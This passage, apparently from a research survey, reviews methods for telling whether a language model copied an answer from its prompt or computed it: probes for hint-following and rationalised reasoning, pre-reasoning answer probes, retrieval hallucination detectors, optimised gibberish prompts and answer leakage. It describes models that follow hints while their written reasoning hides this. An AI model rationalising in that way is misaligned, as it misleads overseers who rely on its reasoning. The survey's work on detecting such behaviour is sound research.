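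4. The passage ends with a cue such as "The king is called", and the model completes it.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The main classifier mixes the activations $h_\ell$ from all layers,

$$p(\text{recalled}) = \sigma\Bigl(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Bigr),$$

where the weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. No Wikipedia article contributed to both the training and the test set. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models, averaged over the two classes.

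| What the classifier reads | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the text of the passage | 0.65–0.68 |
| Last layer, at the first generated token | 0.84 |
| All layers, at the first generated token | 0.91–0.92 |
| All layers, at the last token of the name | 0.94–0.96 |

The text alone gives some clues, because passages about well-known names mention countries and nationalities more often. The activations clearly add information beyond the text. But a classifier could score well by detecting whether the model learned the name in training, which is true of all the recalled names and apparently none of the copied ones. It could also score well by detecting whether the answer appears in the prompt, since it does in every copied example and in no recalled one.

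In transfer tests, the classifier was 92–99.6% accurate on SQuAD and WebQuestions without retraining, but it could have achieved this just by detecting whether the prompt contained a paragraph. In these tests, all the SQuAD answers came from a paragraph in the prompt that the model needed, while the WebQuestions prompts had no paragraph and all the answers came from memory.

Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random paragraphs. The classifier still labelled 92% of the answers as recalled, so it wasn't just detecting whether a paragraph was present. In a harder version, the unrelated paragraph contained the right answer. The linear classifier's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72.4%, and the accuracy of a small neural network used in its place fell to 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Some of these apparent errors could be correct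 labels, since a model may copy a word from an unrelated paragraph.

The case most like a correct note is one where the model can answer the question from memory and the paragraph also gives the answer. The classifier attributed 87.1% of these answers to the paragraph. Brink and colleagues rightly conclude that the classifier doesn't merely detect whether the model knows the fact. But this doesn't establish that the model copied 87.1% of the answers. Nobody has labels for this case, and a classifier that only detected whether a relevant paragraph contained the answer would give much the same result.

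Error rates give some independent evidence that the classifier detects the source of an answer. When the answer had to come from the model's memory but the classifier attributed it to an irrelevant paragraph, errors were up to 70% more likely. On prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned, the classifier scored 0.77–0.81 overall, better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. It is less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. On the same kind of prompt, it scored only 0.37 for Mistral-7B when the facts were about companies and their products, which AttriWiki almost entirely lacks.

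### Answers that match a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, took their labels from behaviour. They gave three open models, with four to eight billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using each option in turn as the hinted one. They then compared the answers:

| Without the hint | With a hint for B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | motivated |
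| A | A | resistant |
| B | B | aligned |

Resistant cases are easy to recognise from the answer. The answer doesn't separate motivated from aligned cases, because both end in B. The written reasoning may not help either, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer to get the value of a cosine. For two of their three types of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin made the task harder by excluding responses whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

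Their probe predicts the label of a new activation $x$ from training examples $x'$ near it, and measures distance as

$$\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top} M\,(x-x')} .$$

Training adjusts the matrix $M$ to give more weight to the directions that matter for the label. This non-linear probe usually did better than a linear one, but for Llama-3.1-8B the linear probe did better after the written reasoning.

The probe separated motivated from aligned cases better using activations from the end of the reasoning than GPT-5-nano did using the prompt, reasoning and answer. The advantage was clear for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B but smaller for Llama. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full reasoning. When the probe also had to tell motivated cases from resistant ones at this stage, its average AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5-nano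 is a small, older model, so a stronger model might do better.

They also trained probes to identify the hinted option. In one layer of Qwen, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell nearly to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* had also found the hinted option readable at the end of the reasoning in an older Qwen model. This suggests that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. But the hinted option was also readable when the model didn't choose it, so finding it in the activations isn't evidence that the model used it.

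It is less clear what the main probe has learned, because an aligned hint is usually right and a motivated one is usually wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without hints. Hinting at each option in turn gives 400 prompts. The hint matches the model's own answer in 100 of them, and 80 of these hints are right. Only 20 of the other 300 hints are right. If the model follows right and wrong hints equally often among these 300, 93% of the motivated cases have a wrong hint, compared with 20% of the aligned cases. Calling a case motivated whenever the hint is wrong would then give an AUROC of about 0.87. Models probably follow right hints more often, which would weaken this rule, but a probe that detects whether the model represents the hinted option as correct could still do very well. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct hints differently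 and leave this for future work. Comparing motivated and aligned cases only among wrong hints would be a good check.

Like deleting the note, these labels can't show whether the model copied its answer in an aligned case. A classifier trained on them learns to classify copied answers in these cases as independent. At best, it predicts what the model would do without the hint, and a researcher who knows where the hint is can find that out more reliably by rerunning the prompt without it.

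### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

A model may also settle on an answer before writing any reasoning when the prompt contains no hint. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. Their probe uses the activations $x$ at the last token before the reasoning. Its direction is the difference between two averages,

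$$w = \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{model later answers yes}) - \operatorname{mean}(x \mid \text{model later answers no}),$$

and it scores a new question by how closely its activation points along $w$. They shuffled which answer was option A, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC |
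|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped this model most. For the other four models, its AUROC on this task was only 0.69–0.78. This fits Kudo and colleagues' view that models work out multi-step problems while writing. But reasoning also raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on anachronisms by 12 points, even though the probe could predict the model's final answers almost perfectly.

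Another language model could also predict many of these answers from the text of the questions. To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations while the model wrote. This changed the answer more often than adding equally long vectors at right angles to it. The model sometimes made a false claim that supported its new answer, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases it gave correct reasons and then a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, Cox and colleagues also added the direction while the model wrote the final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards "yes" or "no".

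Reasoning can still change an answer that a model settled on early. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. In GPT-OSS 20B, which its developers trained to reason at length, the probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and adding the direction had almost no effect on the answers.

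Finding an answer in a model's activations before the model writes it doesn't show whether the model copied or computed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 before it writes anything, so a probe could find that sum as early as it could find an answer copied from a note.

### Scoring reliance on documents

Another group of detectors looks for unsupported answers in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents that a search has added to its prompt. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, start from the idea that such errors occur when copying heads contribute too little and MLPs add too much stored knowledge. They compute two scores for each answer token:

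- The external context score $E$ takes the 10% of document tokens that a head attends to most, averages their last-layer activations, and measures how similar this average is to the answer token's activation.
- The parametric knowledge score $P$ converts the residual stream into next-token probabilities before and after an MLP, and measures how much the MLP changed them.

The detector adds up these scores over selected heads and MLPs, with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

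$$H = \alpha \sum_{\text{MLPs}} P \;-\; \beta \sum_{\text{heads}} E .$$

A high $H$ suggests an unsupported answer. In Llama-2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had a higher average $E$ for supported answers. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people checked against the documents, ReDeEP's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.82 for three Llama models. Sun and colleagues call the scores proxies that may not be exact.

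Using $H$ to distinguish copying from computing would be a mistake, because a correct note supports the answer 95 whether the model copied it or added the operands. MLPs also take part in addition, so a high $P$ could come from either calculation or recall.

There is also a serious problem with the test data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, separated the three tasks in RAGTruth. The results for Llama-2 7B were:

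| Task | Share of answers unsupported | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | | 0.73 |

A rule that flags every answer in the structured-data task and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's. The prompts for that task contain JSON data, which a linear probe could detect perfectly from the activations. For the other two models, ReDeEP's overall AUROC was 0.82 and 0.75, but it never exceeded 0.67 on any single task. Ordinary linear probes often did at least as well as ReDeEP, but neither method worked on different data. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on the training data and testing it on a data set not used to train or tune it.

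In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) raise a different objection, that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to errors without showing that the scores measure use of the documents. To estimate reliance on the documents, LUMINA replaces them with random ones and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. To estimate reliance on stored knowledge, it measures how late in the network the prediction settles. Yeh and colleagues checked that these measures behave as expected on average, such as that reliance on documents is higher when the model has documents. On HalluRAG, which contains only question answering, LUMINA's AUROC was 0.92–0.99, compared with 0.68–0.79 for ReDeEP. But when the model can answer from either the documents or stored knowledge, replacing the documents has the same weakness as deleting a note. Checking averages over many thousands of tokens doesn't remove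 that weakness for an individual answer.

Yeh and colleagues also found that Llama-2 7B detected errors in Llama-3 8B's answers at least about as well as Llama-3 8B itself did, so the detecting model needn't be the one that wrote the answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses only this approach, computing signals similar to ReDeEP's in a separate model that reads the finished text. This is convenient for checking commercial models, but a separate model's activations contain no record of how the model that wrote the answer reached it. If those activations work equally well, the detector is probably detecting whether the documents support the answer rather than where the answer came from.

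Strong MLP activity doesn't always signal an error. *InterpDetect* (2025) reuses ReDeEP's two scores on longer pieces of text, but Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found in *FACTUM* that MLPs changed the residual stream more when a model cited the right source. The best signs also differed between models. In a 3-billion-parameter model, attention and MLPs pushed in similar directions when a citation was correct, while in an 8-billion-parameter model they contributed separate information. The data included only 93 and 107 wrong citations for the two models, and another language model supplied the labels, so the details may change with more data.

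### Removing the shortcuts

Artificial examples can make a detector look much better than it is. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on errors a model was told to make, but only 66–69% on errors models made by themselves. Planted notes may be similarly easy to detect. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 when documents contradict what the model knows, but 0.69 when there are no documents. A correct note doesn't contradict what the model knows, so a detector that works on wrong notes may not work on correct ones.

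Chen and colleagues also found that wrong training labels do more harm when the errors depend on the example than when they are random. Labels based on behaviour have errors that depend on the example, because a copied answer looks independent only when the model could have answered the question without help. The errors are therefore concentrated among easy questions.

Suppose we train a classifier for the running example only on prompts with wrong notes. If the note is 87 and the correct sum is 95, an answer of 87 is copied and an answer of 95 is computed. The prompts have the same format and we can match the difficulty of the sums, but the model is still about to write the number in the note in every copied example and a different number in every computed one. A classifier that detects only this match would be perfect on the training data, but would label every answer as copied when the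 note is right.

Adding other prompts removes this shortcut:

| Prompt | Answer | Label | Answer in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague got 87. 36+59= | 87 | copied | yes |
| A colleague got 87. 36+59= | 95 | computed | no |
| A colleague is 95 years old. 36+59= | 95 | computed | yes |
| A colleague got 95. 36+(illegible)= | 95 | copied | yes |

These prompts introduce new cues, such as the word "years" and the illegible operand. A text-only baseline would show how well a classifier can predict the labels from those cues alone, and varying the wording would weaken them. The label in the third row also assumes that the model doesn't take the colleague's age as an answer, which the researcher can check by setting the age in the prompt to 87.

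Even then, the classifier has no labelled examples of the case that matters, where the note is correct and the model can also do the sum. The researcher could label some by clamping the sum and marking an answer as computed if it changes despite the correct note.

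## Prompts found by automated search

A program can search for a prompt that makes a model give a chosen answer. Unlike the notes considered so far, which anyone can read, the prompts it finds are often gibberish. Suppose a weak model fails at 36+59 but writes 95 when a string of unrelated word fragments comes first. The string may contain the answer in a form that people don't recognise, which would make 95 a copied answer. Or it may bring out an ability to add that the plain question did not.

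A typical search begins with arbitrary tokens. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist replacements that should make the chosen answer more likely, tests them and keeps the best. The search needs the answer as an input, so information about the answer can enter the prompt even if nobody intends this.

### Reaching an output

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system to a desired state. It calls an output $y$ reachable from a fixed text $x_0$ if some prompt makes the model continue the text with $y$. The paper excludes the trivial case where the user writes $y$ in the model's place, but its definition allows prompts that contain $y$. The prompt "A colleague got 95." is therefore a valid way to reach 95 from "36+59=".

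If $R_k(x_0)$ is the set of outputs reachable with at most $k$ prompt tokens, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets when

$$\Pr\{y \notin R_k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.03$, for example, at most 3% of the targets are out of reach.

The experiments tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all now old models, on short passages from Wikipedia. The program searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a particular token the most likely next token after the passage.

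| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The passage's actual next token | over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought most likely | over 85% |
| Any token, drawn evenly from most to least likely (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These shares are minimums, because a better search might have found prompts that this one missed.

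Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs of a single attention layer are out of reach. Let $r$ be the part of the layer's output, computed from the fixed text alone, that is perpendicular to the desired output. No prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output if

$$\lVert r \rVert > k\gamma ,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the token vectors. The limit rises in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts rule out less. They left open whether a similar result holds for a full transformer block.

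These results don't show how a model arrives at an output. At most one of the 75 likely tokens can be the passage's actual next token, so nearly all the targets in that test were other continuations, and the search still found prompts that produced most of them. Anyone who presents an optimised prompt that yields 95 should therefore run the same search for 94 and 87. If it succeeds as easily with those, finding a prompt for 95 is not evidence that the model added.

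A short prompt also has enough room to encode an answer. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are $2^{160}$ possible ten-token prompts. Two two-digit numbers have only 179 possible sums, so a single token could identify the right one. But listing the answers to 1,000 random sums takes about 7,000 bits, and ten tokens hold only 160. If one short prompt makes a model solve 1,000 new sums, most of the information must come from the operands and the model's weights. This argument fails when the answers follow a pattern simple enough to fit in the prompt.

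### Prompts that learn the pattern of the answers

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) found such patterns in LAMA, a benchmark that measures which facts a model learned in training. LAMA covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, and the model has to fill in the missing word in sentences like "Dante was born in …". The paper's main model was BERT, an early transformer. With prompts written by people, BERT got 31.1% right. AutoPrompt, which searches for a string of real tokens, raised this to 42.2%.

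Their own method, OptiPrompt, drops the requirement that the prompt consist of tokens and adjusts vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ directly. For each relation, it keeps the model fixed and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D} \log p(o \mid s, v_1, \dots, v_m),$$

where $D$ contains up to 1,000 training facts, each with a subject $s$ and a correct answer $o$. OptiPrompt reached 48.6%. None of the training facts appeared in the test, so it would be natural to conclude that BERT had known these extra facts all along.

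But the training facts revealed a lot about the test answers. Antarctica was the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and French was the answer to 60% of those about native languages. A simple classifier that used only the words in each subject's name got 24.6% of the test right without any language model. It learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

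To test whether prompts could exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced all the model's weights with random numbers and repeated the search. A random network contains no learned facts, so its correct answers must come from the search. OptiPrompt scored 17–20% on random versions of four models, compared with 45–53% on the trained versions. Nearly all the random versions' correct answers came from prompts that made the network give the most common answer.

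The control is most informative when scores are compared one relation at a time. On continents, OptiPrompt scored 86.3% with trained BERT and 72.3% with the random network, while the human prompt scored 25.4%. On capitals, the random network scored zero, and OptiPrompt scored 61.3% with trained BERT, slightly below the human prompt's 62.1%. Subtracting the random network's score from trained BERT's doesn't give the share of facts BERT has stored, because BERT may also have stored some of the facts that guessing "Antarctica" gets right.

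A prompt can be biased toward one answer even when the search method scores zero on the control. AutoPrompt got almost nothing right with random networks, probably because searching over real tokens is harder there. With trained BERT, however, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Readable prompts can have the same bias. When an earlier search method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", the share of BERT's answers that were "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9%.

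Zhong and colleagues therefore added stricter controls. They trained two versions of BERT directly on the training facts, one with all its weights randomised and one with only its token embeddings randomised. A test fact counted as easy if either version or the simple classifier got it right, and as hard otherwise.

| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.5% | 24.3% |
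| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over the human prompts almost disappears on the hard facts, but OptiPrompt keeps a lead of nearly nine points. That lead is reasonable evidence that OptiPrompt drew out some knowledge the human prompts missed. It isn't conclusive, since the hard facts may follow patterns that none of the controls detected. Zhong and colleagues also stress that the split can't show which strategy produced any particular answer.

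For prompts that are supposed to bring out a model's ability to add, the control could work as follows:

1. Search for the prompt on one set of sums and test it on another. Choose the sums so that no answer or last digit is especially common.
2. Hide the operands and see which answers the prompt favours by itself. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me the Facts!*, describe a later method that corrects for this bias by making all candidate answers equally likely when the subject is missing.
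3. Repeat the search on several copies of the model with random weights, using the same sums, prompt length and number of steps.
4. Train those copies, and a simple classifier, directly on the sums from the search.
5. Compare the optimised prompt with a readable one on the test sums that every control gets wrong.

This procedure is little help when only one sum is in question. OptiPrompt could make a random network give the same answer to everything, so it could presumably make one write 95. The control also misses prompts that contain the answer in disguised form. If the search on the trained model finds "ninety-five" in another language, those words won't help the random copy, because a network with random weights can't interpret them.

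### What happens inside the model

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared readable and optimised prompts inside two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, again using facts from LAMA. In OPT-1.3b, human prompts gave 28.8% accuracy, AutoPrompt 46.1% and OptiPrompt 58.0%. When they repeated the searches on three random versions of this model, AutoPrompt got nearly everything wrong and OptiPrompt at best produced the most common answer.

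They then recorded which MLP neurons each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the activated neurons overlapped by 33–66 for two prompts of the same kind, but by only 13–26 for prompts of different kinds. The few neurons most typical of OptiPrompt responded mainly to punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters. Kervadec and colleagues say they don't know how these neurons help produce the right answer.

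Two prompts can activate different neurons and still get their answers from the same source. Human prompts that activated similar neurons tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 between neuron similarity and answer agreement in OPT-1.3b. When human prompts were compared with OptiPrompt's, that correlation was about zero. The wording of an optimised prompt can be a better clue to the answer's source than the neurons it activates. One prompt that AutoPrompt found for continents consists of the place name followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". It contains the most common answer, "Antarctica", which the model could simply copy.

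Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. They sampled 100 responses to a readable prompt $p^*$ and looked for a prompt $p$ that made those responses as likely as possible. This approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\bigl[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\bigr],$$

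which is zero when both prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", they found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Its divergence was 3.7, compared with 19.4 for a fluent question that GPT-4 wrote after seeing the responses.

Parts of this prompt are meaningful. It keeps "aerate soil", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". The most successful searches started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, so some readable words may be left over from that guess. The other fragments also matter, because replacing a single token with a placeholder generally disrupted garbled prompts more than readable ones.

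For a question with one right answer, however, a low divergence doesn't show that the garbled prompt encodes the question rather than the answer. If a model always responds with 95 to both "36+59=" and "Write 95", the divergence between these prompts is zero. Many of the garbled prompts also worked on other models, including GPT-4, but prompts that encoded the answer would work on them equally well.

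In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, a follow-up with 17 open models of up to three billion parameters, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained probes to distinguish garbled prompts from their readable counterparts. The probes were highly accurate even with only a few activation values. Setting the most distinctive values to zero changed the model's predictions, but in most layers it affected readable and garbled prompts about equally. These values therefore identify garbled text but aren't especially important for processing it.

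They also converted the activations at each layer into next-token predictions. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two prompts in a pair started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. The final convergence is unsurprising because the search had selected prompts that produce similar outputs. A copied answer and a computed one might differ in the middle layers, but the researchers did not look for intermediate steps there.

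None of these three studies distinguishes between answers that the prompt supplies and answers that the model computes using a skill the prompt evokes. They compare optimised prompts with readable ones, and either group could produce both kinds of answer. A detector trained on their data would therefore recognise strange text rather than copied answers.

As with a readable note, it is more useful to keep the optimised prompt and change the operands. But if the new question is 36+48, an answer that is neither 95 nor 84 is weak evidence either way, since a prompt tuned to one exact question may stop working when the question changes. Clamping the sum could help in that case, but the low overlap between neurons suggests that directions found with readable prompts may not transfer to garbled ones. The clamp needs a control with an optimised prompt under which the model is known to add.

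### Optimisers that leak the reference answer

An automatically written prompt can also leak an answer in plain language. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes a system that learns what users should include in their prompts. It works with questions that lack necessary details. One language model receives a question and its reference answer, and follows a set of guidelines to write a fuller prompt. A second model receives only that prompt and answers it. The system keeps revising the guidelines to improve the second model's score.

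Suppose the question is "How many stickers does Maya have now?" and the reference answer is "36+59=95". A good prompt would supply the missing operands by stating that Maya had 36 stickers and received 59 more. A leaking prompt would state that she now has 95. Both lead to the right answer, so optimising only for the score does not favour the good prompt.

On school word problems with all the context removed, GPT-4.1-mini got 1.1% right from the original question and 90.6% from prompts written with the optimised guidelines. It got 96.4% right on the complete problems. Most of the improvement may well come from restoring the missing facts, but we can't tell from the score.

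To limit copying, Richter and colleagues scored each prompt by the text it shared with the reference answer. If $P$, $A$ and $Q$ are the sets of six-character sequences in the prompt, the reference answer and the original question, the leakage score is

$$\lambda = \frac{|(P \cap A) \setminus Q|}{|A \setminus Q|} .$$

This measure is the share of the answer's sequences that also appear in the prompt. The table applies it to the question "36+59=" with the reference answer "15, carry 1, so 95", which contains 13 sequences.

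| Prompt | Sequences shared | $\lambda$ | Reveals 95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59= 15, carry 1, so 95 | 13 | 1 | yes |
| 36+59= Remember to carry 1. | 3 | 0.23 | no |
| 36+59= The answer is 95. | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A colleague got ninety-five. 36+59= | 0 | 0 | yes |

The harmless advice scores higher than two prompts that reveal the answer. If the reference answer were just "95", it would contain no six-character sequence, so the score would be undefined.

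The system rejected prompts that scored above a threshold of 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the task. Richter and colleagues set these thresholds so that almost no ordinary, fully specified prompt would fail. Before the guidelines were optimised, this check rejected 3–10% of the generated prompts. Also rejecting prompts with phrases such as "The correct answer is" raised the share rejected on medical questions from 6.7% to 18.0%. Many of the leaks on those questions were evidently bare conclusions that scored below the threshold.

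Other leaks passed both checks. Richter and colleagues list paraphrases of the answer and prompts that narrow down the possibilities, for example by turning a solved problem into a question. "Is it true that Maya has 95 stickers?" would be such a leak. They found no guidelines that openly told the writer to copy the answer, but the optimiser still overvalued some that led the writer to leak it by accident.

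As a further check, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the original question and the generated prompt and asked it to reconstruct the reference answer. They scored each reconstruction by how much of its wording matched the reference answer in the same order. On mathematical and medical questions, the generated prompts made reconstruction no easier than ordinary, fully specified prompts did. On programming tasks, reconstruction was easier, partly because the task descriptions omitted details that the tests required. For example, one test expected a function to return a special value for an empty string, which the description didn't mention. Including that detail in the prompt makes the task clearer but reveals part of the solution.

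Matching the wording of a long worked answer is a poor way to detect a single leaked number. A model that reconstructs the answer may have computed it from a prompt that leaks nothing, so this check also leaves unclear whether the answer was copied or computed. Hiding the operands from the reconstructing model would help. If it still produces 95 without seeing 36 or 59, the prompt probably leaked the answer.

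## How far the tests have been checked against known mechanisms

To validate a test for copying, researchers have to show that it correctly labels answers known to be copied or computed, including answers unlike those they used to develop it. They have to check for errors on both kinds of answer. Suppose a test correctly labels 90% of copied answers and 90% of computed ones, and 100 of a model's 1,000 right answers are copied. The test labels 90 of the copied answers as copied, but also 90 of the 900 computed ones, so half of its "copied" labels are wrong.

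Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as the last of three steps in reverse engineering a network, after dividing it into parts and describing what each part does. Nobody wrote the algorithms in a trained language model, so there is usually no known mechanism to check a description against. Some researchers therefore build models whose mechanisms they know in advance.

### Models with known mechanisms

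*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so for "x a x" it outputs 1, 1/2 and 2/3. In the compiled model, an MLP assigns 1 to each "x" and 0 to every other token, and an attention head in the next layer averages these values. A researcher can check whether an interpretability method finds these two components.

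Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use separate dimensions for separate features, which makes them easier to analyze. The Tracr paper also predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic models to follow known programs:

1. They assign each step of a compiled program to an attention head or MLP in a new model.
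2. They run the program and the model on one input, but replace the value of a step, and the activation of its assigned component, with those from another input. Training rewards the model for changing its output as the program does.
3. They also replace the activations of components with no assigned step, and training penalises any change in the output.

An earlier method left out the third step, so unassigned components could still contribute to the computation. With that step included, replacing an unassigned component in the 16 main models changed the output at most 9% of the time, and usually 0%. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, some unassigned components had large effects. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement. Even in these models, the mechanism is known mainly with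 respect to the kind of intervention used in training.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 small models to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output and discards each connection whose replacement makes little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps. ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well, but a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen EAP score 91% of the time. The models had unusually small gradients, which may have put EAP at a disadvantage, so the ranking might not hold for ordinary models.

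None of these models can show whether a method can tell copying from computing within a single model, because each contains only one algorithm. A useful test model would have one circuit that copies a note, another that adds, and a known rule for which one determines the output.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), comp
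ares methods mainly on models that learned their mechanisms in ordinary training. Its four tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The four models trained this way range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model, trained to follow a known circuit, covers only the name task.

One part of the benchmark scores circuits by their faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. If $m$ is the gap between the logits of the original answer and the answer to an altered prompt, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

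$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the researcher has replaced every component. If the gap is 8 for the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate this for circuits of ten sizes and combine the results, so that the score doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of size. Methods that estimate effects from gradients or learn which connections to keep did best.

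The other part of the benchmark tests methods that locate an intermediate value. As in Merin's clamp, the researcher replaces the value and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search, which uses examples of such replacements to learn the relevant directions, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are related to the transcoders behind attribution graphs, did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition in which results improved from combining several circuit-finding methods, discarding components with unstable effects, and using nonlinear methods to locate values.

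These scores show that some methods predict the effects of interventions better than others. But nobody knows the true circuit in any of the four ordinary models, so a high score on them doesn't prove that a method has found it.

The benchmark includes both copying and computing, but in separate tasks. One prompt states that a box is brown and asks what colour it is, so the answer comes from the prompt. The arithmetic prompts ask for sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits. No question can be answered both by copying and by computing, and a method can score well on both tasks without labelling any answer as copied or computed.

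Merin's controls for intermediate values come closer to a check against a known mechanism. When the model had to name the capital of a city's country, clamping the unwritten country usually changed the answer, while replacing the directions for the copied city name never did. The clamp could therefore distinguish a value the model had derived from one it had copied from the input. But it doesn't show what the model does with that value. In the two-step sums, replacing a written $b$ changed the answer $a$ in 63% of the cases where $a=0+b$, even though the model only had to copy $b$.

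### More than one circuit can fit

Matching a model's behaviour doesn't always identify its mechanism. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1. It combines six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0 .$$

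The network's output always equals $x_2$, because the other terms cancel. The table compares it with two smaller circuits.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Whole network | $v_1$ alone | $v_2 \oplus v_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only $v_1$ copies an input, while the circuit with $v_2$ and $v_4$ calculates the same value from both inputs. Both match the network perfectly, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit, which here is the one that copies. The same preference could mislead someone studying 36+59 with a note that gives the correct answer, since copying two digits may well need fewer components than adding.

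Hadad and colleagues developed methods to prove that a circuit matches a network over a continuous range of inputs, a much stronger result than showing a match on a sample of inputs. They tested the methods only on vision models, and such a proof would not rule out a different circuit that matches equally well.

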